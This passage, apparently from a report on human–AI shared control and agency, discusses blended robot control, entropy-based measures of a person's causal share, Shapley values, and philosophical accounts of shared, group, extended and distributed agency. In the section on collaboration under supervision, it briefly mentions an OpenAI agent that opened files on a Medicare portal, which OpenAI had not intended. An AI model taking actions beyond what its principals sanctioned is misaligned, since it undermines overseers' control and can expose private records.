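Trautman also explains that engineers make the weights add up to one so that the combined command is never stronger than the inputs. If both weights were 1 and both parties steered fully left (−1), the command would be −2, twice as sharp a turn as either wanted. The fixed total is therefore a sensible rule for driving motors.

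*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) tested blending in simulation, with one object to reach and another in the way. The robot had a fixed weight of 0.6, and the results agreed with Trautman's prediction that blending can be unsafe near obstacles.

### What the weight measures

In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of sharing control of a robot arm. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They did two tasks in simulation, including putting cups on plates, and 13 of them did two more with a real arm, including taking a pen out of a cup. In all the shared-control methods, the robot had full control whenever the person gave no input.

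| Who controlled the arm | Success in simulation | Success with a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person takes over completely when giving input | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no better than a person alone, but with the real arm it was nearly twice as successful, so averaging can work well despite its flaws. It didn't reduce people's workload in simulation. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task required people to keep pushing in the opposite direction to the robot, and averaging opposite movements largely cancels them out.

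The blend weighted by agreement shows why a weight is a poor measure of control. Its weights depend on how closely the direction in which the person wants to move matches the robot's. The person gets 99.75% of the weight if the directions are opposite, half if they are at right angles, and 0.25% if they are the same. In that last case, the arm moves in the direction she is pushing, although she would have almost no control on the zero-sum model. When two inputs are identical, their average is the same whatever the weights, so the weights don't measure whether she gets the movement she wants.

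Other designers also let the weights vary. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for teaching robots by correcting them, gives the person more weight when she disagrees with the robot, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or when she pushes hard. That makes a crash like the one in the pillar example less likely, since a person who sees it coming can push harder. But the person then has to notice the danger and fight the machine for control, which users complain about. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020) say in *Natural Gradient Shared Control* that blending can add to people's workload when the assistance goes against what they intend, that tuning the weights for every user and task is tedious, and that a badly tuned blend can be worse than following the person or the machine alone.

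### Choosing a plan that suits both

Trautman proposes choosing a plan instead of averaging two. The machine estimates how likely various plans are, both its own and the person's. It then picks the most probable pair, treating a pair as less probable the further apart its two plans are.

In the pillar example, suppose the machine slightly prefers to pass on the right and gives that plan a probability of 0.55, against 0.45 for the left. From the joystick, it estimates a 90% chance that the person wants to go left. The score for each pair is the product of the two probabilities, multiplied by 0.135 if the plans differ. (All the numbers are invented, but the penalty comes from Trautman's formula with one particular setting.)

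| Person's plan | Machine's plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.405 |
| Left | Right | 0.067 |
| Right | Right | 0.055 |
| Right | Left | 0.006 |

The chair goes left, as the person wanted. It doesn't go straight ahead, because the machine assigns almost no probability to plans that end in a collision. The machine can still control how sharply the chair turns and how far it stays from the pillar. Its second-best plan is nearly as good as its best, so using that plan sacrifices very little.

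Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, uses two driving examples to argue that adding a guard that ignores any unsafe-looking human input does not fix blending. In the first, an inattentive driver looks up, panics and jerks the wheel although the car has everything under control. Blending would average the two inputs into a dangerous swerve, which a guard would prevent. In the second, a car has to merge into heavy traffic. Its software never finds a gap that is safe enough, but the driver makes eye contact with someone who is letting her in. The guard overrides her, and the car stays where it is. Trautman's method would keep merging available as an unlikely plan, and the driver's input could make it the most probable joint plan. In his view, levels of automation have the same flaw as blending.

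These are thought experiments, and Trautman says he performed no experiments for the 2015 paper. The method also depends on a good model of the operator. Suppose the machine mistakes the operator's push to the left for a slip and estimates only a 20% chance that she wants to go left. The score for both going left falls to 0.09, the score for both going right rises to 0.44, and the chair goes right. The machine has overruled her, even though by its calculation the plan suits them both.

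Simple models of the operator bring back some of blending's problems. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that many later methods represent the user's intention as a bell curve centred on her current action. If she is driving towards a pillar and hasn't yet decided which side to pass, her most likely intention under such a model would be to hit it.

People may also dislike a machine that guesses well. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) compared blending with a method that moves the robot arm according to its estimate of which object the user wants. People using two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block or a glass were faster and gave less input with this method in most trials. But *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) reports survey results in which some users said the robot did things they didn't expect. Others seemed happy with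 what it did even though they didn't feel in control. One user let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when it was heading for the wrong object. She gave less input than before and still got the object she wanted, so less input doesn't have to mean less control over the result.

### Measuring a person's causal share

The weights in a blend describe how a machine combines two inputs. A different question is how much of the result was due to the person, which is her causal share. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate it using entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, because a person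 who always guesses heads will usually be right. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Let $Z$ be the outcome and $Y$ the machine's part in it. Douer and Meyer define the human's share as

$$\frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)},$$

which is the uncertainty left in the outcome once someone knows the machine's part, divided by the total uncertainty. If the machine's part settles everything, the human's share is 0. If it reveals nothing about the outcome, the share is 1.

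Suppose the bank's system recommends approving half of all loans, and the loan officer overrides 10% of its recommendations to approve and 10% of its recommendations to reject. His decisions have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the system's recommendation reduces that uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so his share is 0.47. If he followed every recommendation, his share would be 0, although he would still sign every decision.

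The measure doesn't show whether the officer had good reasons, since he would also get 0.47 if he overruled one recommendation in ten by rolling a ten-sided die. It also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, which may not be true of a new employee or a frequently updated AI system.

Douer and Meyer developed the measure with autonomous weapons in mind. They conclude that the human share is often low even when people have important tasks, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. An operator with no independent information has formal but not real authority over each target.

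### When people take on too much

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory quality inspectors and judged on each trial whether a rectangle was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the two groups overlapped, so the students could not be sure from height alone. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. The students earned a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

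In the first experiment, half of the 60 students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half saw easier ones. All worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. The table compares the students' measured share with the optimal share, which they would have had if they had made the best use of both the rectangle and the light.

| Student's ability | System's ability | Optimal share | Measured share |
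|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

Students took on far more responsibility than was optimal when they were bad at the task and the system was good at it. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system's light. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. In this case a larger human share was a sign of worse decisions, which is a problem for the view that the human share should be maximised.

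In the second experiment, 30 students worked with the difficult rectangles and two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One system was set to the same priorities as the students. The other was set to put much more weight on avoiding missed defects, so it caught 99.6% of them but also showed a red light for 65% of intact items. With the first system, the students' optimal share was 12% and their actual share was 43%. With the second, their optimal share was 73% and their actual share was 85%.

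The optimal human share thus rose from 12% to 73% solely because the system's priorities changed. Neither the students nor the system got better or worse at telling items apart. The system now showed a red light in 80% of trials, and the light was right only about half the time, so the students had to rely more on their own eyes. This is a problem for any attempt to infer a person's share from the abilities of the two parties.

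The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. Their ratings rose and fell with the measured shares, and they judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. But they were mostly young engineering students doing a simple task for small rewards, and people in a real factory may judge their contribution differently.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found such a difference at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor shows that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic cleaning process. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors gives a false alert, and if the operator trusts it, detergent ruins the milk. Climbing up to check the tank takes about 15 minutes and delays production, which costs 750 shekels on average, while ruining a tank of milk costs an average of 5,040.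 Even when he suspects that the tank still has milk in it, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. The expected cost is then about 11 shekels for trusting the alert and 748 for checking, so he should always trust it, and if he does, his causal share is zero.

The researchers described a case in which an operator trusted a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought his responsibility was low. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held him fully responsible. Only one person in each of five roles took part, so this is more of an anecdote than a survey, but it still shows how a person's causal share can differ from the blame he gets.

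### The same measure for both parties

If the student's share is 12%, Douer and Meyer's formula doesn't imply that the system's is 88%, because they apply it only to the human. One can also swap the two parties and measure how much uncertainty is left once the human's part is known, but the calculations that follow are an extension of their measure and don't appear in their papers.

In the experiments, students had the final say, so anyone who knew a student's choice also knew the outcome. If that choice counts as her part, the system's share is 0, because no uncertainty is left for it to explain, and the two shares add up to 0.12. Learning either the colour of the light or the student's choice removes the other 88% of the uncertainty, since the two usually match, so that portion belongs to neither party alone.

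The total can also be greater than one. Suppose a person and a machine each say yes or no, with equal probability and independently of each other, and a loan goes ahead only if both say yes. It goes ahead a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Half the time the machine says no, and then the outcome is certain. The other half of the time it says yes, and everything depends on the person, which leaves 1 bit. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the person's share is

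$$\frac{0.5}{0.81} \approx 0.62.$$

The machine's share is the same, and the two add up to about 1.23.

The total is higher still if the outcome depends on whether the two inputs differ (an exclusive-or). A hall light with a switch at each end works this way, because flipping either switch always changes the light. If a person and a machine each set one switch at random, you learn nothing about the light from either switch alone, and each party gets a share of 1, for a total of 2.

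| How the outcome depends on the two inputs | Human share | Machine share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens only if both say yes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| It happens only if they differ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It copies the human and ignores the machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The inputs are always identical, and it copies them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum model fits the third row, where only one party matters. The last row resembles a case in which an officer and an AI system have learned the same rules from the same files. Either could have made the decisions alone, so neither has a share of its own, even though someone or something clearly made them.

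The total goes above one when the two inputs together reveal more about the outcome than the sum of what each reveals alone. It drops below one when the inputs mostly repeat each other. The shares therefore depend on how people and machines behave, not only on their powers. Suppose both must still say yes, but the machine now does so 90% of the time and the person 50%. Both have a veto, but the person's share is about 0.91 and the machine's about 0.24, because the machine rarely uses its veto and so usually leaves the decision to the person.

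This measure counts only what is unique to each party and leaves out whatever they share, so a defender of the zero-sum model can object that it was never supposed to add up to a fixed total. The defender could restore a fixed total by dividing the shared part between the parties, but would have to add a rule for dividing it, because the formula doesn't include one.

### Two ways to count contributions

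Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern took a different approach in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility concerns a single event that has already happened. It asks how many other things would have to change before a party's action made the difference between this outcome and another. If the smallest such number is $N$, the party's score is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

If a loan needs approval from both the officer and the system, and both approve, either could have stopped it without any other change, so $N$ is 0 and each scores 1, for a total of 2. If one approval would have been enough and both approve, the officer's approval matters only if the system changes its answer. $N$ is then 1, and each scores 1/2, for a total of 1. When a committee votes 11–0, five other members would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each member scores 1/6 and the total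 is about 1.8. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six members in the majority scores 1, and the total is 6.

On this measure, the dairy operator scores 1, because his button press ruined milk that would otherwise have been fine. The faulty sensor also scores 1. He scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure because it averages over all the alerts, and a sensible operator always does what the sensor indicates. The two results are compatible because the first is about what caused this accident and the second is about what the operator adds to the system over time. Douer and Meyer prefer averages because they want to help designers compare systems before anything goes wrong.

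The Shapley value divides what a group earns together into shares that always add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose an officer working alone would earn a bank £60,000 a year, the AI system alone would earn £20,000, and together they earn £100,000. The officer adds £60,000 if he joins first and £80,000 if he joins second, so his Shapley value is the average, £70,000. The system adds £20,000 if it joins first and £40,000 if it joins second, so its value is £30,000. The two values add up to £100,000.

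The same figures can give other totals, however. The officer and the system would earn a total of £80,000 if they worked separately. The bank would lose £80,000 without the officer and £40,000 without the system, which adds up to £120,000. The officer and the system earn an extra £20,000 only when they work together. The first method leaves this out, the second counts it twice, and the Shapley value counts it once and splits it equally between them.

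Shapley values add up to what the whole group earns because Shapley made that a requirement. It is one of the few axioms, or conditions that any acceptable division has to meet, from which his method follows. Others are that members who contribute equally get equal shares and that a member who adds nothing gets nothing. Without the requirement on the total, other measures become possible. In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed one for voting, based on how often a member's vote would be decisive if everyone else voted at random. If an officer, a manager and an AI system decide by majority vote, each vote is decisive half the time under this measure. Their three scores add up to 1.5, while their Shapley values are a third each and add up to 1.

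A fixed total can therefore be an accounting convention. Even if an AI system's share of a bank's earnings is correctly calculated as 30%, that isn't evidence that the system took anything from the officer. His share has fallen from 100% to 70%, but the value credited to him has risen from £60,000 to £70,000.

### Somebody has to pay

The best reply is that courts and firms still have to divide costs. If a wheelchair injures a passer-by and a court sets damages at £100,000, the user's and the manufacturer's payments have to add up to £100,000. Saying that each was 100% of the cause would not help the judge divide that sum. Many legal systems divide fault between parties by percentage for this reason. Firms have the same problem when they split a bonus or a repair bill.

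The reply is correct, but the fixed total here is a sum of money. A court can find that the user and the manufacturer were both necessary for the accident and still order the user to pay 40% of the damages and the manufacturer 60%. It may base these percentages on how careless each was, which is a separate question from who deserves blame. If the manufacturer's percentage goes up, the user pays less, even though she did just as much to cause the accident.

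Dividing a loss into shares that add up to the total can make the loss harder to avoid. Suppose an error in a lending system will cost £100,000 unless either the bank or the vendor spends £60,000 on extra checks. If they have agreed to split any loss equally, each would spend £60,000 to save only £50,000, so neither pays for the checks and together they lose £100,000 instead of £60,000. If each had to pay the full £100,000, either would rather pay for the checks than let the error happen, but their payments for an error would total twice the loss.

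Holmström proved a general result of this kind in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When nobody can observe how hard each team member works, then under fairly standard assumptions, no rule that divides the team's output among its members, with nothing left over or added, will get them all to put in the best amount of effort. His solution was to bring in an outsider who takes any surplus or covers any shortfall, so that the members' shares no longer have to add up to the total.

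## Can agency belong to a person and an AI system together?

Agency can belong to a person and an AI system together in some senses, but the senses differ greatly in what they require of the machine. Suppose a programmer works with an AI agent for an afternoon and then says, "We fixed the bug." She could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What "we fixed the bug" means | What the AI agent needs |
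|---|---|---|
| Shared agency | She and the agent acted on connected intentions | Intentions, or states that do the same job |
| Group agency | Together they form a body with goals and views of its own | A part in that body's procedures |
| Extended agency | The agent worked as part of her mind, so she fixed the bug | To be reliable, easily available and trusted |
| Distributed agency | Several people and devices produced the fix, and none did so alone | To make a difference to the result |

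In the zero-sum model, no part of the agency in a decision belongs to both the person and the AI system. Shared, group and distributed agency all conflict with this assumption. Extended agency doesn't, because the system's contribution counts as the person's own.

### Acting on shared intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of shared agency in papers from the 1990s and in his book *Shared Agency* (2014). Roughly, two neighbours share an intention to paint a house together if they meet these conditions:

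- Each intends that the two of them paint the house.
- Each intends that they do so because both of them intend it, and through individual plans that fit together.
- Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

The neighbours don't share an intention if one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue. A gangster who intends to "go to New York together" with a man by locking him in the boot of a car doesn't share an intention with him either, because the plan bypasses what the man intends.

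A machine might be able to meet these conditions. Bratman explains intentions by their role in planning. An intention settles what a person will do, prompts her to work out how, and rules out conflicting options. In 1988 he and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned this idea into a design for AI systems. When a coding agent writes a plan, works out the steps and revises them after the programmer changes her own plan, the agent's plan plays much of the role of an intention.

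It is harder to say whether the agent intends that the two of them fix the bug together or only that the bug gets fixed. A human colleague who wanted to fix it together would help the programmer if she got stuck on her part, whereas one who wanted only the result might do her part himself without telling her. Researchers could test which of these an AI agent does, although a critic could still deny that its behaviour shows what it intends.

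The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks acting together also requires obligations to each other. In *Walking Together* (1990), she argues that two people on a walk together are committed to each other, so if one walks ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. The programmer doesn't owe the agent an explanation if she closes her laptop halfway through the job, which for Gilbert would be a reason to deny that they were acting together. Bratman thinks such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but aren't essential to them.

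Zhang and Varshney deny that people can share intentions with current AI systems. They start from an account by the philosopher Ben Laurence, which they illustrate with a ship's crew in a storm. The captain knows that the ship is heading for a safe harbour. A sailor hauling a rope may not know the whole plan, but he can explain what he is doing by what the crew is doing, and he can rely on the captain to know the rest. Zhang and Varshney call this epistemic deferment. It lets people act intentionally as part of a group without each of them understanding everything.

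In their example, a playwright replaces an actor with an AI tool that reads the lines aloud. The actor defers to the playwright about the play as a whole, and the playwright can rely on the actor's understanding of her part. They think the tool doesn't defer to him and that he can't rely on it in this way, because it has no understanding. Here they follow the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, who holds that acting together requires "consciousness of consciousness", meaning that each party is aware of the other's awareness of what they are doing.

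The argument depends mostly on this last condition. Without it, the ship example might count in favour of AI agents, since an agent's steps often make sense only as part of a larger project that the programmer understands. If Rödl is right, better planning won't turn an AI agent into a partner unless it is also conscious, whereas on Bratman's view consciousness may matter less than whether the agent's plans reliably adjust to the person's.

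### Collaboration under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, requires less than shared intentions. He grades agents by what they can do within a limited area, such as traffic. A basic agent pursues goals in response to its surroundings. A principled agent does so while following rules. A supervised and deferential agent also acts under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct and respond by defending or changing that conduct.

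Nyholm thinks an automated car is more than a basic agent. It finds its way to a destination, follows traffic rules, and defers to the driver or the engineers who update it. But it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it did, so he doesn't regard it as a responsible agent.

He then compares the car with a small child. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own, because the game was her idea. If the parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm thinks the car is like the child raking leaves, because the traveller chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive. He treats military robots the same way, because they pursue goals that officers have set.

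On this account, whether a machine acts alone depends on who set the goal and who can step in, not on how much of the work the machine does. Nyholm limits the account to machines that people can stop or update, and he accepts that a machine beyond human control wouldn't be collaborating with anyone. The OpenAI agent that opened files on the Medicare portal is hard to classify because people had started its research task, but OpenAI said it had not intended the agent's actions.

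One objection is that these conditions are too easy to meet. A cook sets an oven to 180 degrees, keeps an eye on it and can switch it off, and the thermostat responds to the temperature inside. Few people would say that the cook and the oven bake a cake together the way two cooks do. Nyholm can reply that a car follows rules and represents its surroundings, while an oven follows no rules and barely represents anything around it. But more rules and better sensors may not turn use into collaboration. The child with the rake probably understands that her parent wants a tidy garden, while a car has no such understanding of its passenger. If that understanding is what makes the raking a joint activity, the passenger is only using the car, however sophisticated it is.

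AI agents built on language models are a harder case than the cars of 2017. They can state the user's goal in their own words and ask for clarification when an instruction is unclear. Bratman's followers disagree with Zhang and Varshney about whether that amounts to understanding.

Shneiderman, who measures human control and automation on separate axes, wants designers to drop the language of partnership. He writes that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He argues that designers who stop imitating human teammates will make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors, and that it will be clearer which people are responsible. His example is surgical robots that let surgeons cut more precisely in hard-to-reach organs.

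He is arguing against the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues, whose *Coactive Design* (2014) treats people and robots as parties to a joint activity. But their advice differs from his less than their vocabulary does. They want people to be able to see what a robot is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it, and a surgeon would want all of this from her robot whether she called it a partner or a tool.

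### Groups with views of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, partly because a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

Suppose a bank has a lending committee made up of a loan officer, a manager and an AI system. The bank's rule is to lend only if the borrower can repay, her business plan is sound and she has offered enough security.

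| | Can she repay? | Is the plan sound? | Is there enough security? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question, then the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three members would refuse the loan. But if they vote on each question separately and then apply the rule, the committee will grant it. The committee could instead vote directly on the loan and refuse it unanimously, but that would contradict its answers to the three questions.

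List and Pettit conclude that, to stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt views that most of its members reject. They regard a group as an agent if it has a procedure for forming such views, has goals, and acts on those views and goals. They don't suppose that there is a separate mind beyond those of the members.

The committee could have this kind of agency even if the AI system on it isn't an agent. The system only needs to answer three questions, which a simple formula could do.

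List (2021) compares corporations and AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Both are non-human, pursue goals, and make a difference to the social world. The description of a University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, similarly notes that group agency is a sort of artificial agency, since people create and shape corporations. If a corporation can be an agent without being conscious, a lack of consciousness doesn't by itself stop an AI system from being one. List thinks consciousness might matter to whether an AI system deserves a stronger moral status, a possibility he calls very hypothetical for now.

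Some people doubt that groups are agents at all. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions with one another. A sceptic could say that "the committee decided" is only shorthand for what its members did under a rule. List and Pettit can answer that someone who knew only what each member thought of the loan would wrongly predict a refusal. Predicting what the committee does requires knowing its procedure and its answers to the separate questions.

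A programmer and her AI agent usually don't form a group of this kind. They have no procedure for reaching a joint view, and because she can overrule the agent, her view is the pair's view. A company that runs many agents under standing rules is a better candidate.

The committee also makes it hard to calculate human and machine shares. Humans cast two of its three votes, which suggests a human share of two thirds, but both humans opposed the loan that it granted. The managers made the difference by deciding that the committee should vote on questions instead of loans. They could change the result without changing anyone's vote or the AI system.

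### A machine as part of a person

Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a different idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that a person's beliefs can be partly outside their head. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook.

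Clark and Chalmers don't think this is true of every object a person consults. As *Enacting Media* summarizes their view, the device has to be reliable, trustworthy and accessible. They also considered requiring that Otto had consciously accepted the information in the past, which he did when he wrote it down.

If a device is part of a person's mind, what she does with it is her own action. In the notation of the zero-sum model, the machine's contribution moves from $m$ to $h$. An upgrade to the device would then increase her agency without a machine gaining or losing any.

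The bank's scoring system probably fails these tests. The loan officer didn't write its contents, and he has had no chance to accept or reject a new score before it appears. An AI assistant that stores and retrieves his own notes is much closer to Otto's notebook. The test of trust also creates a tension when applied to AI systems that generate new material. Otto accepts his notebook's entries without checking them, which is reasonable because he wrote them. An officer who accepted scores in that way would come closer to meeting the conditions for an extended mind, but he would never catch a mistake.

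Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains, tools and other people, and that fears about AI often overlook this. He mentions research that found human players of the board game Go began to make more original moves after AI systems had surpassed them. But he thinks people will have to learn which AI suggestions to trust, a skill Otto hardly needs when he uses his notebook.

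The best-known objection comes from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who develop it in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They accept that a notebook can be closely coupled to a mind but deny that this makes it part of one. They parody this inference by saying that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that words in a notebook, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people have agreed what the marks stand for.

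Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single brain cell doesn't think either, but it is still part of a system that does. This answers the joke but leaves open how to tell which coupled objects belong to the system. Adams and Aizawa want a mark that separates thinking from everything else, and philosophers don't agree on one. The dispute may matter less than it seems for questions about agency, because on either view Otto gets to the museum by using his notebook and couldn't get there if somebody took it away.

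Generative AI also produces cases that don't fit well into either the mind or the outside world. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for processes that lie between what a person intends and what an external resource adds. For example, someone writing an email may begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, then accept a suggested ending because it seems to be what she meant. She hadn't intended those words before seeing them, but accepting them wasn't simply copying someone else's sentence either.

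Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, draws on the idea of the extended mind to recommend that AI systems work as "care prostheses", tools that help people notice and meet one another's needs. A prosthetic leg is valuable because it gives agency back to its wearer, and being able to walk by itself would not make it more valuable. A car that alerts a drowsy driver to an unlit cyclist works as a care prosthesis, but one that decides to sacrifice its passenger to save others, without ever having asked her, does not.

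### Action spread across people and devices

The extended mind is still one person's mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that research on distributed cognition looks instead at how thinking is divided among people, objects and established practices.

The classic study is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a US Navy crew worked out its ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The crew repeated this every few minutes. Nobody worked out the position alone, and part of the work was built into the chart, which let the plotter solve a geometry problem by drawing straight lines.

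When the ship's main compass failed, the crew had to do extra arithmetic for every bearing. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient way of dividing the sums, although nobody had designed it. Hutchins took this as evidence that a team can have abilities its members lack. But the captain could still order a turn, so one person can have the final say over an action that a dozen people and devices make possible.

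The sociologist Bruno Latour went further and applied the word "actor" to devices. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he considers a door that people keep leaving open. Its owners can try to train every visitor, hire a porter to shut it, or fit a mechanical door-closer. Latour calls the last option delegation, since the device takes over the porter's job. People also have to adapt to the device. If the spring is too strong, a small child or someone carrying a heavy box can't get through, whereas a porter would have held the door for them.

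The sociologist Werner Rammert, in work he began with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer in 2002, distinguishes three levels of agency to capture differences in what machines do. At the lowest level, something merely brings about a change, as a door-closer does. At the middle level, it could have acted differently, as when navigation software picks another route because of traffic. At the highest level, people explain its behaviour by intentions and reasons. The levels apply to people too, since someone who locks her front door out of habit may briefly act at a low level.

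Critics object that treating people and things alike hides who can answer for an action. Parks discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, but the software classified her several different ways, and Uber had set it not to brake hard in an emergency unless the safety driver intervened. The driver wasn't paying enough attention. Parks argues that people need somebody who can explain what happened, apologise and repair the harm, and that neither an algorithm nor a network can do this.

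Latour's defenders can reply that he treats people and things alike to describe events, and that this doesn't make them equally answerable. Including the devices in the description may even make it easier to find the people who are answerable. An inquiry limited to human actions in the car might have stopped at the inattentive driver. Examining the software leads to the engineers who decided that the car wouldn't brake hard by itself. This is a good reply as long as the inquiry goes on to name those people. Rammert's levels help here, because only an agent who can give reasons can answer for anything.

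Recent accounts of "co-agency" between people and AI systems are attempts to include that step. *Behind the Paper*, a commentary on the article *From Assistants to Agents* (2026), describes a framework with four dimensions: initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility attribution. For the bank, these would be who starts the process, which loans the system may decide, who can check or reverse its decisions, and who is responsible for them. Each can change without the others, so the bank could let the system decide larger loans while adding more checks. The framework provides questions but no way to measure the answers, but a bank that used it would at least not describe its arrangements with a single number.

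Other researchers still describe agency with something like a single number. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* compares three traditions in research on joining people with machines. One regards agency as an extension of the body, another as something that emerges from a whole network of people and technology, and the third as a dial that designers set for each task. The dial is closest to the zero-sum model. Setting it to 60% may be a sensible choice about who does which task, but Hutchins's sailors show that the figure captures little of how the parts of the work depend on one another.

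### Who feels in control?

Psychologists study the sense of agency, a person's feeling that she causes her own actions and their effects. They can ask people how much control they felt, or they can use an effect called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and hears a tone shortly after, the two events seem closer together in time than they really are. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes an early experiment in which researchers used magnetic brain stimulation to make people's muscles move. The movement and the tone then seemed further apart. Many psychologists therefore took a shortened interval as a sign that a person felt she was acting.

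Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory had to steer an aircraft away from others in its path at four levels of automation, in random order. At the lowest level, they chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set it. At the highest level, the computer did everything and the participants only watched. After each manoeuvre, they estimated the delay before a message showed whether it had worked, which was actually 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds.

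The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed and the less people felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures were closely correlated for each participant. People felt less in control when the computer had chosen the heading, even if they pressed the same button at the end. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews other experiments that help to explain this, in which people felt more agency when they had more options.

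These results fit a single scale running from human to machine, but the study is small, and the task changed under full automation. Nobody pressed a button in that condition, so participants timed the delay from a green light and a sound instead, which may have affected their estimates. Automation also had no clear effect on estimates of the shortest delay. And the study measured only what the participants felt, so it can't show that the machine gained what they lost.

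Experiments with two people suggest that felt agency has no fixed total. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study in which some participants ordered others to perform an action. Those who obeyed felt less agency than when they chose freely, and those who gave the orders also felt less than when they acted themselves. Cooperation can have the opposite effect. *Turning on the we-mode*, a review of research on joint action, cites an experiment in which binding, an implicit measure of the sense of agency, was stronger when people cooperated on a shared goal than when they worked independently.

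Researchers now dispute what binding measures. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, newer studies found about as much binding without intended actions as with them, and any effect of intention was small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that binding depends on one event causing another. In a virtual reality experiment, the interval still seemed shorter when people merely watched a copy of their own arm press a key. If these critics are right, Berberian and colleagues' participants may have misjudged the delay because automation weakened their impression of cause and effect, regardless of how much agency they felt.

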